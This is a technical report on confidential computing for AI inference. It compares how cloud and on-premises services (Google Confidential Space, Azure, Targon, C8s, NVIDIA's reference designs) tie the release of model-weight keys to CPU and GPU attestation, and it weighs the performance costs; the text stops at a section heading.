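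Software was also the main cause of the 34% to 39% loss. Inference software normally prepares the next step while the GPU works on the current one, but in confidential mode it had to wait for each new token to come back from the GPU. After moving that transfer to a separate worker, the researchers found almost no loss with Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU at 1,024 input and 256 output tokens. Across ten other combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. NVIDIA's tests included the same kind of change, so an operator running older software should not expect the same results.

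Encrypting the links between GPUs slows multi-GPU deployments in a way that software can't fix. In the Blackwell tests, encryption reduced link bandwidth by about 10% to 18%. GPUs exchange much more data when reading the input than when writing each output token, so the slowdown fell from 14.4% with 256 output tokens to about 1% to 4% with 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the throughput.

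Both Blackwell studies tested Qwen3.5-397B with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and 32 requests at once. Confidential mode reduced performance by 1.0% in NVIDIA's test and 8.3% in the benchmark paper's. NVIDIA's test used newer GPUs and outputs four times as long, while the benchmark paper's test turned off the software feature that prepares the next step early. An owner whose users want short answers to long documents should therefore test that workload before relying on either figure.

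All the results come from single servers. According to the benchmark paper, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so data going to another server has to pass through both processors. The paper did not measure how much this slows a model that runs across several servers.

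## How cloud and hosting services tie keys to GPU attestation

A model owner who rents a confidential GPU server from a cloud provider can write release rules only about the claims that reach the key service. If none of those claims is about the GPU, the rules can't require GPU attestation, however good the GPU's evidence is. For each service, the relevant questions are therefore who verifies the CPU, who verifies the GPU, whether the key policy can include a GPU claim, and who holds the key.

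Who writes the key policy also depends on what kind of service the provider sells. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish infrastructure, on which the model owner builds an inference service, from inference that the provider sells through an API. On rented infrastructure, the owner can usually write the key policy. A provider that sells inference normally writes the policy itself, and the customer can at most inspect it.

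### Direct and delegated GPU checks

In a direct check, the key service receives claims about both the CPU and the GPU and tests both against its policy. Trustee and Intel's composite policies allow this. Fortanix describes a commercial version in which its software receives the CPU and GPU reports, validates their signatures and issues a single certificate covering both. Fortanix also says NVIDIA's verifier confirms that the loaded container matches trusted references. This is doubtful because only the CPU evidence covers the software in the VM.

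In a delegated check, the key service tests only the CPU and the VM image, and relies on approved code in that image to test the GPU:

1. The VM boots from the owner's image, and the hardware measures it.
2. A program in the image generates a nonce and asks the GPU for a signed report.
3. The program checks the report's signature, the GPU's mode and its software versions, and stops if anything is wrong.
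4. If the GPU passes, the program sends the CPU evidence to the key service.
5. The key service recognizes the image's hash and releases the key without ever seeing the GPU's report.

This works because the hash identifies the whole image, including step 3's instruction to stop. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes the components for such a check on Google's ordinary confidential VMs. The owner can run the nvattest tool inside the VM to collect the GPU's evidence with a fresh nonce and verify it locally. Google also recommends Secure Boot, which loads only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor. The driver sets up the secure session with the GPU, so a fake driver could undermine every later GPU check.

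A delegated check works only if nobody can turn off the GPU test without changing the image's hash. Suppose the program reads a "skip GPU check" setting from a file that the operator supplies and the hardware doesn't measure. The operator could turn the setting on, leave the GPU in normal mode and still receive the key, because the hash would be the same.

The key service also has to check enough of the image. If its policy covers only the VM's firmware, the operator can boot a different operating system that has no GPU test. If any other program in the VM can request the key, a bug in that program may let an attacker skip the test.

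Errors in the attestation test are another weak point. Google lists a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatch in measurement record 9. The workaround is to stop the VM completely and start it again, since rebooting from inside the VM doesn't help. A developer might instead make the program ignore record 9 to keep the service running. The program would then also ignore a real mismatch in that record, and the key service couldn't detect it.

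Delegated checks are also slower to tighten. Suppose NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw in the GPU's firmware, which is on the operator's card, not in the VM image. With a direct check, the owner could raise the minimum version in the policy, and the next request from a GPU with the old firmware would fail. With a delegated check, the minimum version is usually part of the image, so the owner has to build a new image, approve its hash and remove the old hash.

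Delegating the GPU check to a program in the VM works with any key service that can check an image hash. The program can test details that the cloud's tokens leave out, and it can repeat the test after the key arrives. A direct check also depends on code in the VM to collect evidence from the right GPUs, so the two approaches differ less than they first appear to. But a direct check evaluates that evidence against a policy outside the VM, which the owner can change without rebuilding anything.

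### Google Cloud's GPU condition

Confidential Space is Google's service for running a container on a locked-down operating system, so that even the person who starts the workload can't see inside it. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* record general availability on machines with one NVIDIA H100 GPU from April 29, 2026. A workload obtains a key in four steps:

1. Google's launcher software in the VM fetches a signed token from Google Cloud Attestation, Google's verifier.
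2. The workload presents the token to a workload identity pool, which the owner configures with a condition on the token's claims.
3. If the claims meet the condition, the workload receives a Google access token for an account that may use the key.
4. The workload sends the wrapped data key to Google's Cloud KMS, which unwraps it and returns it.

In Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment*, the data owner creates the key in their own project, and it stays in Cloud KMS. Because this is still a cloud-held KMS, the risks described earlier apply.

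The condition in step 2 can test GPU claims, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*. The following example combines several of the tests on that page, with dots where an owner would put the container's real hash.

```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
&& assertion.dbgstat == "disabled-since-boot"
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:..."
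&& size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
&& size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
&& has(assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus)
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus[0].hwmodel == "GCP_NVIDIA_H100"
```

The first three lines require a supported production version of Google's operating system image. The next three require the owner's container, with its start-up command and environment variables unchanged by the operator. The last three require a GPU entry, confidential mode and an H100.

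The mode must equal "ON". A rule that only excludes "OFF" would accept "DEVTOOLS", a developer mode that follows the same steps as "ON" but turns off the security protections. The owner can also check the versions of the GPU driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. Both versions are text values, so a list of approved versions is safer than a greater-than test.

This is a direct check for the owner, but no claim on Google's list shows whether the GPU's firmware measurements matched NVIDIA's reference values, so the owner has to trust Google to reject a GPU that fails. The list also doesn't show whether Google's verifier examines the GPU's signed report or accepts a result from Google's software in the VM.

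The GPU claims have changed quickly. In a December 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the mode claim was a preview feature and covered only the GPU driver. The current list still defines the mode as the status of NVIDIA's driver, and includes the card's model, identity and firmware version separately. An owner should therefore test those details as well as the mode.

Confidential Space accepts only one GPU per VM. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so at one byte per parameter it can hold fewer than 80 billion parameters, which is too few for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

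Cloud KMS receives an access token rather than attestation evidence, so anyone the owner has directly permitted to decrypt can get the key without going through the pool and its GPU test. In the sample code of Google's *Trusted Space codelab*, a tutorial for a related product, Cloud KMS returns the data key in an ordinary reply, whereas Trustee encrypts the key to a public key in the attestation evidence. An attacker who stole the access token from a VM using Google's sample method could probably use it from another machine until it expired.

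### Google's control over approved images

The "STABLE" test gives Google some control over when a key is available. Google Cloud supports each stable operating system image for about six months and can remove the label earlier if it finds a critical vulnerability. From April 1, 2027, it will also remove the label when support ends. This helps prevent an attacker from getting the key by starting an old, flawed image, because the image loses its approval even if the owner forgets about it.

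But an owner who doesn't update by Google's deadline loses access to the key. A stricter test for "LATEST" would cut off access sooner, since an image keeps that label for only about a month. The launcher fetches a new token every hour, so a VM that has been running for weeks could fail its next check after Google publishes a newer image.

On Google Cloud's Intel machines, an "up to date" status means that the processor firmware matched Intel's reference values when Google began installing it. Google Cloud doesn't guarantee that its machines have kept up with Intel's values since then.

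Since May 20, 2026, Confidential Space has also supported Intel's Trust Authority as an independent verifier. This separates the verifier from the company that runs the host, but Google's identity pool still controls access. Intel warns that during Google's preview period, a VM could receive a token even if its software did not match the reference values. That token would list the software name as "GCE" instead of "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE", so the first line of the example condition would reject it, but a condition that tested only the processor would accept it. An owner who switches to Intel's verifier should also confirm that its tokens contain the GPU claims the condition needs.

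Google hired the security company NCC Group (2025) to assess Confidential Space with Intel TDX, Intel's verifier and access to AWS. The assessment was in spring 2025, about a year before the H100 version became generally available, so it isn't evidence about the released GPU check.

### Google products without the same GPU claim

*Trusted Space codelab* shows that a product's name does not reliably indicate what its key policy checks. The tutorial describes Trusted Space as a trusted execution environment that protects models and keys and works with H100, A100, T4 and L4 GPUs. Its example protects employees' prompts with a key in Cloud KMS and runs the model on a T4, an older GPU without a confidential mode.

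The tutorial's release condition checks the container's hash and location, the account, and whether the machine is a "Shielded VM" running Google's hardened software. It doesn't require a GPU claim or a confidential VM. A Shielded VM protects the start-up process against malicious software, but it isn't a confidential VM. Trusted Space can keep out the employee who starts the workload, but it doesn't protect against whoever controls the host in the way that attested CPU and GPU TEEs do.

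Google Cloud's confidential VM with one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, generally available since August 7, 2026, has real confidential hardware but weaker CPU evidence. It uses AMD SEV, an older technology than SEV-SNP. Google Cloud lists reports signed by the processor's hardware for SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, but for plain SEV the evidence comes from a virtual security chip (vTPM) that Google implements in software and manages. The owner therefore has to trust Google for the CPU evidence, even if the GPU's attestation is strong.

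Outside Confidential Space, Google's verifier supports only AMD SEV. Google's H100 machines use Intel TDX, the combination that the security company CENSUS evaluated in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*. A model owner who rents one of these machines as an ordinary confidential VM therefore needs another verifier for the CPU, plus the GPU test inside the VM.

### Keeping the key in AWS

An owner can run the model on Google's machines and keep the key with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google Cloud supports this by letting a workload in Confidential Space present its attestation result to AWS's access-control system, IAM. Neither company then controls both the host and the key store, which reduces the risk of keeping the key in a cloud provider's KMS.

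The cost is that the GPU claim gets lost on the way. In the December 2025 list, the claims that Google converts into tags for AWS policies are:

- the support labels of the operating system image
- either the container's hash or the identity of whoever signed it
- the Google project
- the zone where the VM runs.

None of these tags describes the GPU, or even the type of CPU, so an AWS policy based on them has to leave the GPU check to other software. The policy can require the hash of a container that tests the GPU before requesting the key from AWS.

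The tag format can also cause mistakes, because Google joins the support labels into one string, such as "LATEST=STABLE=USABLE". A policy that required exactly "STABLE=USABLE" would reject a new image until it lost the "LATEST" label, at about a month old.

A key service outside both clouds can improve on this by checking the GPU claims directly, if the attestation token includes them. Google Cloud lets a workload request a token for any outside service, with that service's own nonce, although the service may have to validate the token itself.

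AWS has its own attestation mechanisms, including Nitro Enclaves (isolated VMs that run beside an ordinary one) and attested instances, and the owner can attach conditions to keys in AWS KMS. Google's token support doesn't establish whether any of these mechanisms can attest a GPU. Before relying on one to protect weights, an owner should find the exact GPU claim in AWS's documentation and confirm that a key policy can test it.

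### Microsoft Azure

Azure's confidential GPU VMs combine an AMD processor using SEV-SNP with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Microsoft says the TEE spans the VM on the CPU and the attached GPU. This describes how the hardware protects data, but doesn't establish that Azure's key service checks the GPU.

With Secure Key Release, the Azure feature described earlier, Azure Key Vault compares claims from Microsoft's attestation service with the key's policy. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* defines a condition as a claim name, an operator such as "equals", "greater" or "exists", and a value. The grammar doesn't prevent an owner from naming a GPU claim, so whether a policy can check the GPU depends on whether Microsoft's attestation service supplies such a claim.

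The published examples don't establish that Azure's key release checks GPU attestation. The example in *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, from Microsoft, requires a VM to use AMD SEV-SNP and to comply with Azure's rules for confidential VMs. A VM with no GPU could meet both conditions. Neither condition identifies the software in the VM, so the model owner can't rely on that software to check the GPU either. To do that, the owner would need to add claims that identify the approved image, including its GPU test.

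The Azure draft by Kostal and colleagues suggests that Microsoft intends to support direct checks, but it isn't evidence of a working feature. The draft covers Intel TDX, whereas the confidential GPU VM on Microsoft's June 2026 product list uses AMD SEV-SNP.

Azure also sells confidential inferencing, which has a separate key service that protects users' prompts rather than the model's weights. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) explains the architecture. Microsoft's June 2026 list still includes the service, with OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper.

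The user's software encrypts each request with Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that separates the sender's identity from the request's contents. According to *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*, Azure's front-end server and load balancer pass on ciphertext that they can't read. A gateway inside a confidential GPU VM decrypts the request but can identify only the relay that forwarded it, not the user.

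The gateway needs private keys to decrypt requests. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes how Microsoft's KMS generates these keys, replaces them periodically, and releases them to confidential GPU VMs that meet its release policy. Before sending a prompt, the user's software verifies evidence that a trustworthy KMS manages the keys.

In both accounts, key release depends on attestation evidence, but neither passage specifies a GPU report or a GPU claim in the policy. The KMS might check the GPU directly or recognize an approved image that does so. Microsoft calls the policy transparent, so a customer who needs a direct GPU check should look for it there.

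### Targon's disk key and GPU check

Targon rents out GPU servers that belong to independent, anonymous providers, so its operator, Manifold Labs, has even less reason to trust the host than an ordinary cloud customer does. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), who work for Manifold Labs and Intel, describe the system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* and report that it is in production.

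When a provider joins, Targon prepares a VM image for that provider and encrypts it with a new random disk key. It also calculates the measurements the VM should produce when it starts, and stores them with the key in a key broker. The provider downloads the encrypted image and a script that starts the VM and puts the GPUs into Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's protected mode for multi-GPU servers.

A small program that runs early in boot sends the VM's TDX evidence to the broker. The broker has Intel's Trust Authority verify the evidence and compares the measurements with the stored ones. If they match, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only that VM can use, and the VM unlocks its disk and finishes booting.

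Releasing the disk key does not depend on the GPU. The measurements at this stage cover the firmware, the kernel and the early boot files, and the published checks include no GPU claim. The broker could therefore still release the key if a provider edited the script to leave the GPUs in normal mode.

The GPU check happens later, once the VM is running. The VM collects NVIDIA's attestation result, combines it with details about the server, and places them in the user-data field of a new TDX report. The field is too small to hold all this data, so the report presumably contains a hash, with the full data sent alongside. The broker then checks Intel's result, the VM's measurements and the NVIDIA report. Targon marks the server as live and sends it customers' work only if all three pass.

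The provider who left the GPUs in normal mode would therefore get a running VM with Targon's own software, but should not receive a customer's model. The assignment of work to that VM matters more to a model owner than the release of the disk key. Patidar and colleagues describe no separate key for a customer's weights, so an owner who wants direct control of the weights would have to add their own key broker and have it require GPU claims.

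Targon repeats the combined check about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time. A server that fails goes offline, and Targon moves its work elsewhere. If a server's state changed just after a successful check, it could still receive work for up to 72 minutes.

The broker also ties each VM to the provider's IP address to make it harder to copy the encrypted disk to another machine. If the address changes for any reason, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible. An IP address is a weaker tie than a hardware identity, because a provider who controls the local network could give a second TDX machine the same address.

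Other parties, called validators, issue the nonces and pass on the evidence. They lack the credentials to use Intel's service, so they send everything to Targon's broker, which makes the decision. Having many validators therefore doesn't remove the need to trust the broker. The paper's list of trusted components includes Intel and NVIDIA but omits the broker and the service that creates the images and disk keys, although a dishonest administrator of either could undermine the system. Customers also can't yet use Intel's service to verify a server's state independently. Patidar and colleagues leave that for future work.

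### C8s and the limits of a combined report

*C8s* runs its broker, the Certificate Distribution Service, inside a confidential VM. On servers with GPUs, the machine's combined report includes GPU evidence, which the broker verifies along with the CPU measurement. The broker appears to check the GPU evidence directly, though the rules for releasing a key are less clear.

The broker releases a key only if three conditions are met. The VM's launch measurement must be on the approved list with recent enough firmware, the container's hash must be on the signed list, and the key's own policy must allow that combination of measurement and container. None of these published conditions includes a GPU claim. A GPU that fails verification might block the request earlier, but the conditions don't require a GPU to be present, so an owner should test whether the broker releases a key without one.

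In the default arrangement, the customer's own service makes the second check, and the customer can add a GPU condition to it. This would work only if the forwarded report includes the GPU evidence.

In the fallback arrangement, the customer's ordinary KMS can't encrypt a key for a particular workload. The broker proves its own state to the KMS, receives the readable key and passes it on. Because the KMS checks only the broker, it can't directly test the GPU in the machine that will run the model. The customer relies entirely on the broker's code to decide whether that machine gets the key.

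VM size also affects which software can reach the decrypted weights. By default, *C8s* gives each pod, Kubernetes' smallest unit of deployment, its own confidential VM. A GPU in confidential mode can serve only one VM at a time, so pods in separate VMs can't share it. Running a whole server as one VM lets several pods share a GPU, but only the operating system separates them. The broker can refuse to give one company's key to another company's pod on that server, but once the first company's pod has the key, the other pod may be able to read its memory by exploiting a kernel bug.

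### The services compared

"Not established" in the table means that the cited documents don't settle the point. It doesn't mean that the feature is absent.

| Service | Who verifies the CPU | Who verifies the GPU | Can the key policy name a GPU claim? | Who holds the key | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Confidential Space | Google or Intel | Google's token reports the result, but the place of the check is not established | Yes, for one GPU | Google's Cloud KMS, in the owner's project | October 2026; Intel option, May 2026 |
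| Google confidential VM outside Confidential Space | Google for AMD SEV, otherwise a verifier the owner chooses | The owner's code in the VM can do it | Depends on the owner's key service | The owner's choice | September 2026 |
| Google Trusted Space tutorial | Google checks a Shielded VM, not a CPU TEE | Nobody, in the example | None in the example | Google's Cloud KMS | Undated |
| AWS key with a Confidential Space token | Google | The container can do it | No, not with the listed tags | AWS | December 2025 |
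| AWS Nitro Enclaves, attested instances and KMS | Not established | Not established | Not established | AWS KMS | None |
| Azure Secure Key Release | Microsoft's attestation service | Not established | The grammar allows it, but a GPU claim is not established | Azure Key Vault | Example, 2024; grammar, August 2026 |
| Azure confidential inferencing | Not established; the KMS requires attestation evidence | Not established | Not established | Microsoft's KMS, for keys to prompts | 2024, updated December 2025 |
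| Targon | Intel | Targon's broker, after the disk key's release | No for the disk key, but work assignment requires a GPU check | Targon's broker | July 2026 |
| *C8s* | The *C8s* broker, and the customer's service by default | The *C8s* broker | None among the listed conditions | The customer's service or KMS | April 2026 |

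## Developers' designs for protecting weights and users' data

OpenAI's May 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for trusted computing on AI accelerators. Under its proposal, weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity. A developer could then encrypt a model for particular GPUs, so a thief who copied the files could not decrypt them on other machines. OpenAI was asking for research and investment and did not announce a working system. Today's NVIDIA GPUs have such an identity and use it to sign attestation evidence, but the data key still goes to the confidential VM first.

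### The reference design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe their June 2025 paper as a sketch, or reference design. A system built on it could protect the weights, the users' data or both. The design has three components:

- an inference service, which runs the model inside a TEE
- a provisioning procedure, which encrypts the weights and architecture before anyone stores them elsewhere
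- a development and build environment, where engineers write the program that runs in the TEE and package it as an image.

In the inference service, the program in the TEE can communicate only through one fixed tunnel to software on the host. The host software fetches the encrypted weights and relays the program's messages to and from the KMS and the user. The program is a loader that contains nothing specific to one model, so a well-designed loader could serve many models and rarely need changes. The owner would then have fewer new measurements to approve.

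The provisioning procedure depends mainly on where the KMS runs. The build environment needs protection because attestation identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. An attacker who took over the build server could add a few lines of code that send out the weights. If the owner then approved the hash of the altered image, every later check would pass.

### Auditing and rebuilding the serving code

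Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE. They suggest making the program either open source, so that anyone can read the code, or shared source, where the model owner and the service provider own it together and each checks that it protects their own interests. Shared source doesn't seem to meet their requirement, because customers can't read the code that handles their prompts.

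The compiled program may differ from its source code, so reading the source is not enough. If the model owner builds the image alone, the customer can't rule out an added function that copies prompts, and if the service provider builds it alone, the model owner can't rule out one that copies the weights. The paper gives three ways to deal with this.

The first is the reproducible build described earlier, in which the other parties rebuild the published image and compare the results. Every step must be reproducible, from compiling the program to packing it into a container and then into a TEE image. If the container tool wrote the current time into a file, two honest builds would have different hashes, and the parties would need to investigate further to rule out tampering.

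The second is to examine the compiled program with analysis tools and compare it with the source. This takes more judgment than comparing two hashes, because an analyst has to decide whether each difference matters. The third is to use an image from an outside maintainer whose work others have already checked by one of the first two methods. The parties then have to confirm that those checks took place.

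The image also contains code that none of the parties wrote, such as a language interpreter and libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container and adding only what the loader needs. The build tools need checking too. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk whose speakers found that the vendor's website served tools for building programs for SGX, an older Intel TEE, over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools and put malicious code into every program built with them.

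Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, presents the paper as an expansion of RAND's brief advice on confidential computing. The paper usefully lists what a design has to cover, but it reports no tests of a working system, so it is weak evidence that anyone can run one at the scale of a leading model.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post published with the paper, describes a system the company was building for itself. Most of the inference server stays outside the protected area, so engineers can change it often. A small loader runs in a separate VM, decrypts weights and prompts, and sends them to the accelerator. The rest of the server treats the loader as an accelerator.

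A keyserver releases the decryption keys only after the loader's VM proves that the loader is running signed, reviewed code and that debugging is off. The proof comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records each stage of start-up.

The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which confirms that several engineers have reviewed them. Without this rule, an attacker who controlled the rest of the inference server could give the loader a program that copied out the weights. Signing also lets engineers update the model's code without changing the loader's measurements. But the signing key becomes as sensitive as the release policy, because someone who stole the key could sign a program that leaks the weights without changing the loader's evidence.

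Users' data takes a longer path than the weights:

1. The request is already encrypted when it reaches Anthropic's servers.
2. An API server decrypts it, converts the text into tokens and encrypts the result again.
3. The inference server passes the encrypted tokens to the loader.
4. The loader decrypts them and runs the model on the accelerator.
5. The loader encrypts the answer before sending it back through the API server.

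A prompt is therefore readable on the API server, in the loader and in the accelerator. Anthropic calls the API server's security equally important but does not describe it in the post. The weights never go to the API server.

The loader's attestation is also weaker than the CPU and GPU checks described earlier. Anthropic explained that the hardware features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so until they were, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data center. A provider's administrator who controlled the hypervisor might be able to read the loader's memory even if the TPM's proof was valid. The design therefore protects much better against an intruder in Anthropic's own inference software than against a dishonest provider.

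Anthropic was considering letting outside parties check the loader's code and run their own keyservers, which would let them refuse to release a key. It was also considering having the loader limit how much data leaves servers that hold readable weights, and refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content. The classifier would then screen even requests that an intruder sent to the loader.

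All of this was still in progress in June 2025. Anthropic said it was too early to predict which features it might offer, so the post doesn't show that its commercial service protected either weights or prompts this way.

### NVIDIA's designs for customers' own machines

NVIDIA has two reference architectures for running a proprietary model on a customer's own machines, both last updated on June 1, 2026. One uses confidential VMs directly, while the other uses Kubernetes and puts each pod in a confidential VM. Both require attestation of the CPU and GPU before releasing the decryption key for the weights, and both are designed to keep prompts and answers from the model owner.

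In the VM design, the model owner builds the whole image, including the inference server and the program that collects evidence. NVIDIA makes the owner responsible for hardening the image. In the Kubernetes design, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the owner supplies a signed container image and the encrypted model. Someone else supplies the operating system around the container, and NVIDIA does so in the open-source version. The owner has less to build than in the VM design but must trust more outside code in the same VM as the weights.

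| | VM design with Fortanix | Open-source Kubernetes design | Red Hat version of the Kubernetes design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model owner builds | The whole VM image | The container image | The container image |
| Who runs the hardware | The platform operator | The platform operator | The platform operator |
| Verifier | Fortanix Confidential Computing Manager | Trustee | Red Hat's build of Trustee |
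| Key release | Fortanix Data Security Manager | Trustee, with a separate hardware-backed key vault | Red Hat's build of Trustee |
| Status in June 2026 | Validated, with some gaps listed | General release 1.0.0, from May 2026 | GPU features in Technology Preview |

Red Hat uses the label Technology Preview for features that customers can try before the company fully supports them in production. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for Kubernetes describes the open-source version as validated for production use in regulated industries. NVIDIA allows free use of its confidential-computing features for research and trials but requires a license for production.

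NVIDIA's Kubernetes design is less clear about who is responsible for reference values. Its list of responsibilities assigns them to the key-release authority, but in its step-by-step sequence, the confidential-computing software provider and the platform operator register the values for the guest, the container and the GPU. The design is meant to protect the weights from the platform operator, so the model owner should approve every value, even if the operator enters it.

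### Where the model owner's keys are kept

In NVIDIA's VM design, the model owner loads the model's keys and the release policy into an on-premises KMS, so the customer may physically possess the machine that stores the keys. NVIDIA says in its conclusion that the owner controls the keys, but that control depends on the machine enforcing the policy against the people who run it.

Fortanix offers a hardware security module both on customers' premises and as an online service. The online service keeps the keys off the customer's site, but every new VM needs an outside connection to get a key. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for VMs allows the online service for validation and managed deployments. For production systems that customers manage themselves, it calls for a Fortanix-supported arrangement and leaves the details to each deployment. The model owner controls the key's policy in either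 case, so the contract needs to settle who holds the administrator accounts before the encrypted model and its keys arrive.

Fortanix splits verification and key release between two products. Confidential Computing Manager verifies the CPU and GPU, checks other conditions such as the region and the workload's identity, and then issues the combined certificate described earlier. Data Security Manager then releases the model key under its own policy. Fortanix says it releases the key only after both the CPU and the GPU pass.

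NVIDIA's configuration profile for the open-source Kubernetes design calls for a policy that requires "affirming" results for the processor's firmware and the GPU's measurements. An owner who installs Trustee therefore has to replace its default policy, which is much weaker.

### What NVIDIA validated

NVIDIA's example validation of the Fortanix version used Dell servers, each with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The component list on the same page names only the EPYC 9004 and 7003 series. The host also ran Linux kernel 6.14, while NVIDIA recommends 6.17 or later. An operator should therefore record the exact configuration instead of relying on the list, although these differences don't show a security problem. NVIDIA gives no results from tests in which the system should have refused the key.

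The operator's workload also depends on the host operating system. Ubuntu 24.04's standard packages lack some of the host software that AMD and Intel confidential VMs need, so the operator has to install special builds. Ubuntu added standard support for AMD in version 25.04 and for Intel in 25.10. A different build of the VM's virtual firmware may also have a different measurement, which the model owner would have to approve.

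The eight GPUs have about 760 GiB of memory together, but one model may not be able to use all of it. In the Kubernetes design, NVIDIA supports only one RTX PRO 6000 per VM, and the VM design appears to have the same restriction. Even with no memory set aside for anything else, a 96 GB GPU can hold fewer than 96 billion parameters at one byte each. Larger models would need several GPUs in one VM, which NVIDIA lists as supported for the B200 and, in their multi-GPU mode, for the H100 and H200. The example validation did not cover those GPUs.

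NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain. That would let the largest models run across many GPUs without leaving the protected area. NVIDIA's description does not cover how a key broker would check all 108 chips.

In independent research, Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GPU mode protects bulk data but does not always protect the information that accompanies it. For example, the driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU's management processor, but not the data that organizes the message queue. Their findings support the claim that the GPU encrypts weights in transit, but they did not test whether Fortanix or Trustee withholds keys from the machines it should.

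### Why NVIDIA asks for less code review

Unlike Pattern Labs and Anthropic, NVIDIA says the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the release policy. NVIDIA accepts that some customers may still require a source review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build, especially if the code handles their data.

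Model owners have a commercial reason to keep their serving code secret, because it may contain valuable techniques. In the VM design, this secrecy does little to weaken the protection of the weights, since the owner builds the image and knows what is in it. But the customer cannot tell from the image's hash whether the image saves prompts or sends them to the model owner.

The customer can reduce this risk by controlling the network around the VM. In NVIDIA's validated setup, the VM may make outgoing connections to Fortanix's two services and to approved servers for files and applications. If the model owner ran one of those servers, a malicious image could send prompts to it over an encrypted connection, and the customer would see only that some data had left. The customer would be safer hosting the file server and, for sensitive data, requiring a code review.

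NVIDIA also sells an arrangement called Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI developer takes full control of dedicated machines on someone else's premises. The developer operates and verifies the machines itself, so it doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider. This suits a developer who mainly wants to protect weights. A customer who sends prompts to those machines would need separate evidence that the developer's administrators can't read the prompts.

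### Grok and Gemini on Dell servers

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is the best-known developer linked to NVIDIA's on-premises approach. NVIDIA says on its product page that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and customers' data, but in its account of the Dell Technologies World conference, it says that SpaceXAI will bring its latest models to customers' premises in the future. DataCentreNews UK also reports that SpaceXAI and Dell plan to offer Grok either fully on premises or in a hybrid form. The hybrid form could affect privacy because some requests might leave the customer's site.

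Dell Technologies also lists SpaceXAI among the partners in its new offerings. All these statements come from the companies involved or repeat their announcements, so they don't independently confirm that a customer is running Grok this way. The companies claim to protect both the weights and the customer's data, but the statements don't establish who holds the decryption key, who can change the release policy or whether the policy checks the GPU.

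Google's offer was more definite at the time of the conference. NVIDIA said that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's services on customers' premises. DataCentreNews UK names the model as Gemini 3 Flash. The announcements don't explain how the decryption key reaches the server.

In a smaller example, NVIDIA says the speech-recognition company Deepgram works with Fortanix to keep Deepgram's weights and customers' audio encrypted during inference on customers' premises. Fortanix's general design would allow access to the weights only after checks of both the CPU and the GPU, but this too is a vendor's account of its own product.

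### Cohere and Apple

Cohere designed Model Vault Encrypted mainly to protect users' data. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, it protects prompts and responses end to end, even from whoever operates the infrastructure. The customer's software checks the attestation result before it sends a prompt.

That promise does not establish that Cohere also requires attestation before its weights can be decrypted. A TEE would hide the weights in memory while the model runs, but the infrastructure provider could still copy the weight files if Cohere stored them unencrypted.

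Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a user's device. It runs on servers with Apple chips, and the user's device encrypts each request for servers whose software it can verify. The main purpose is to keep users' data from everyone else, including Apple's staff.

NVIDIA now says that its confidential computing will help expand Private Cloud Compute, with NVIDIA GPUs running some of the models behind Apple Intelligence. This is a supplier's statement of plans, and it does not show that the GPUs already process users' requests or that a device will check the GPU's attestation evidence before sending one.

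It also does not establish whether Apple keeps its weights encrypted until a server passes attestation. Apple would have less need to do so in its own data centers, where it both owns the model and operates the platform, though doing so could still protect the weights from its employees. If it placed NVIDIA servers in another company's data center, it would have the same reason as any other model owner to keep the weights encrypted until attestation. Users would have to trust NVIDIA's certificates and firmware as well as Apple's.

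## What insiders and compromised hosts can still do

The protection that attested key release gives a model depends on what an attacker already has. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control every machine, network and storage service outside the TEE, either by breaking in or by working for a company that runs them. Attestation stops such an attacker from getting the key simply by asking for it, but there are still other ways to reach the weights and the users' data.

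### A thief of stored files

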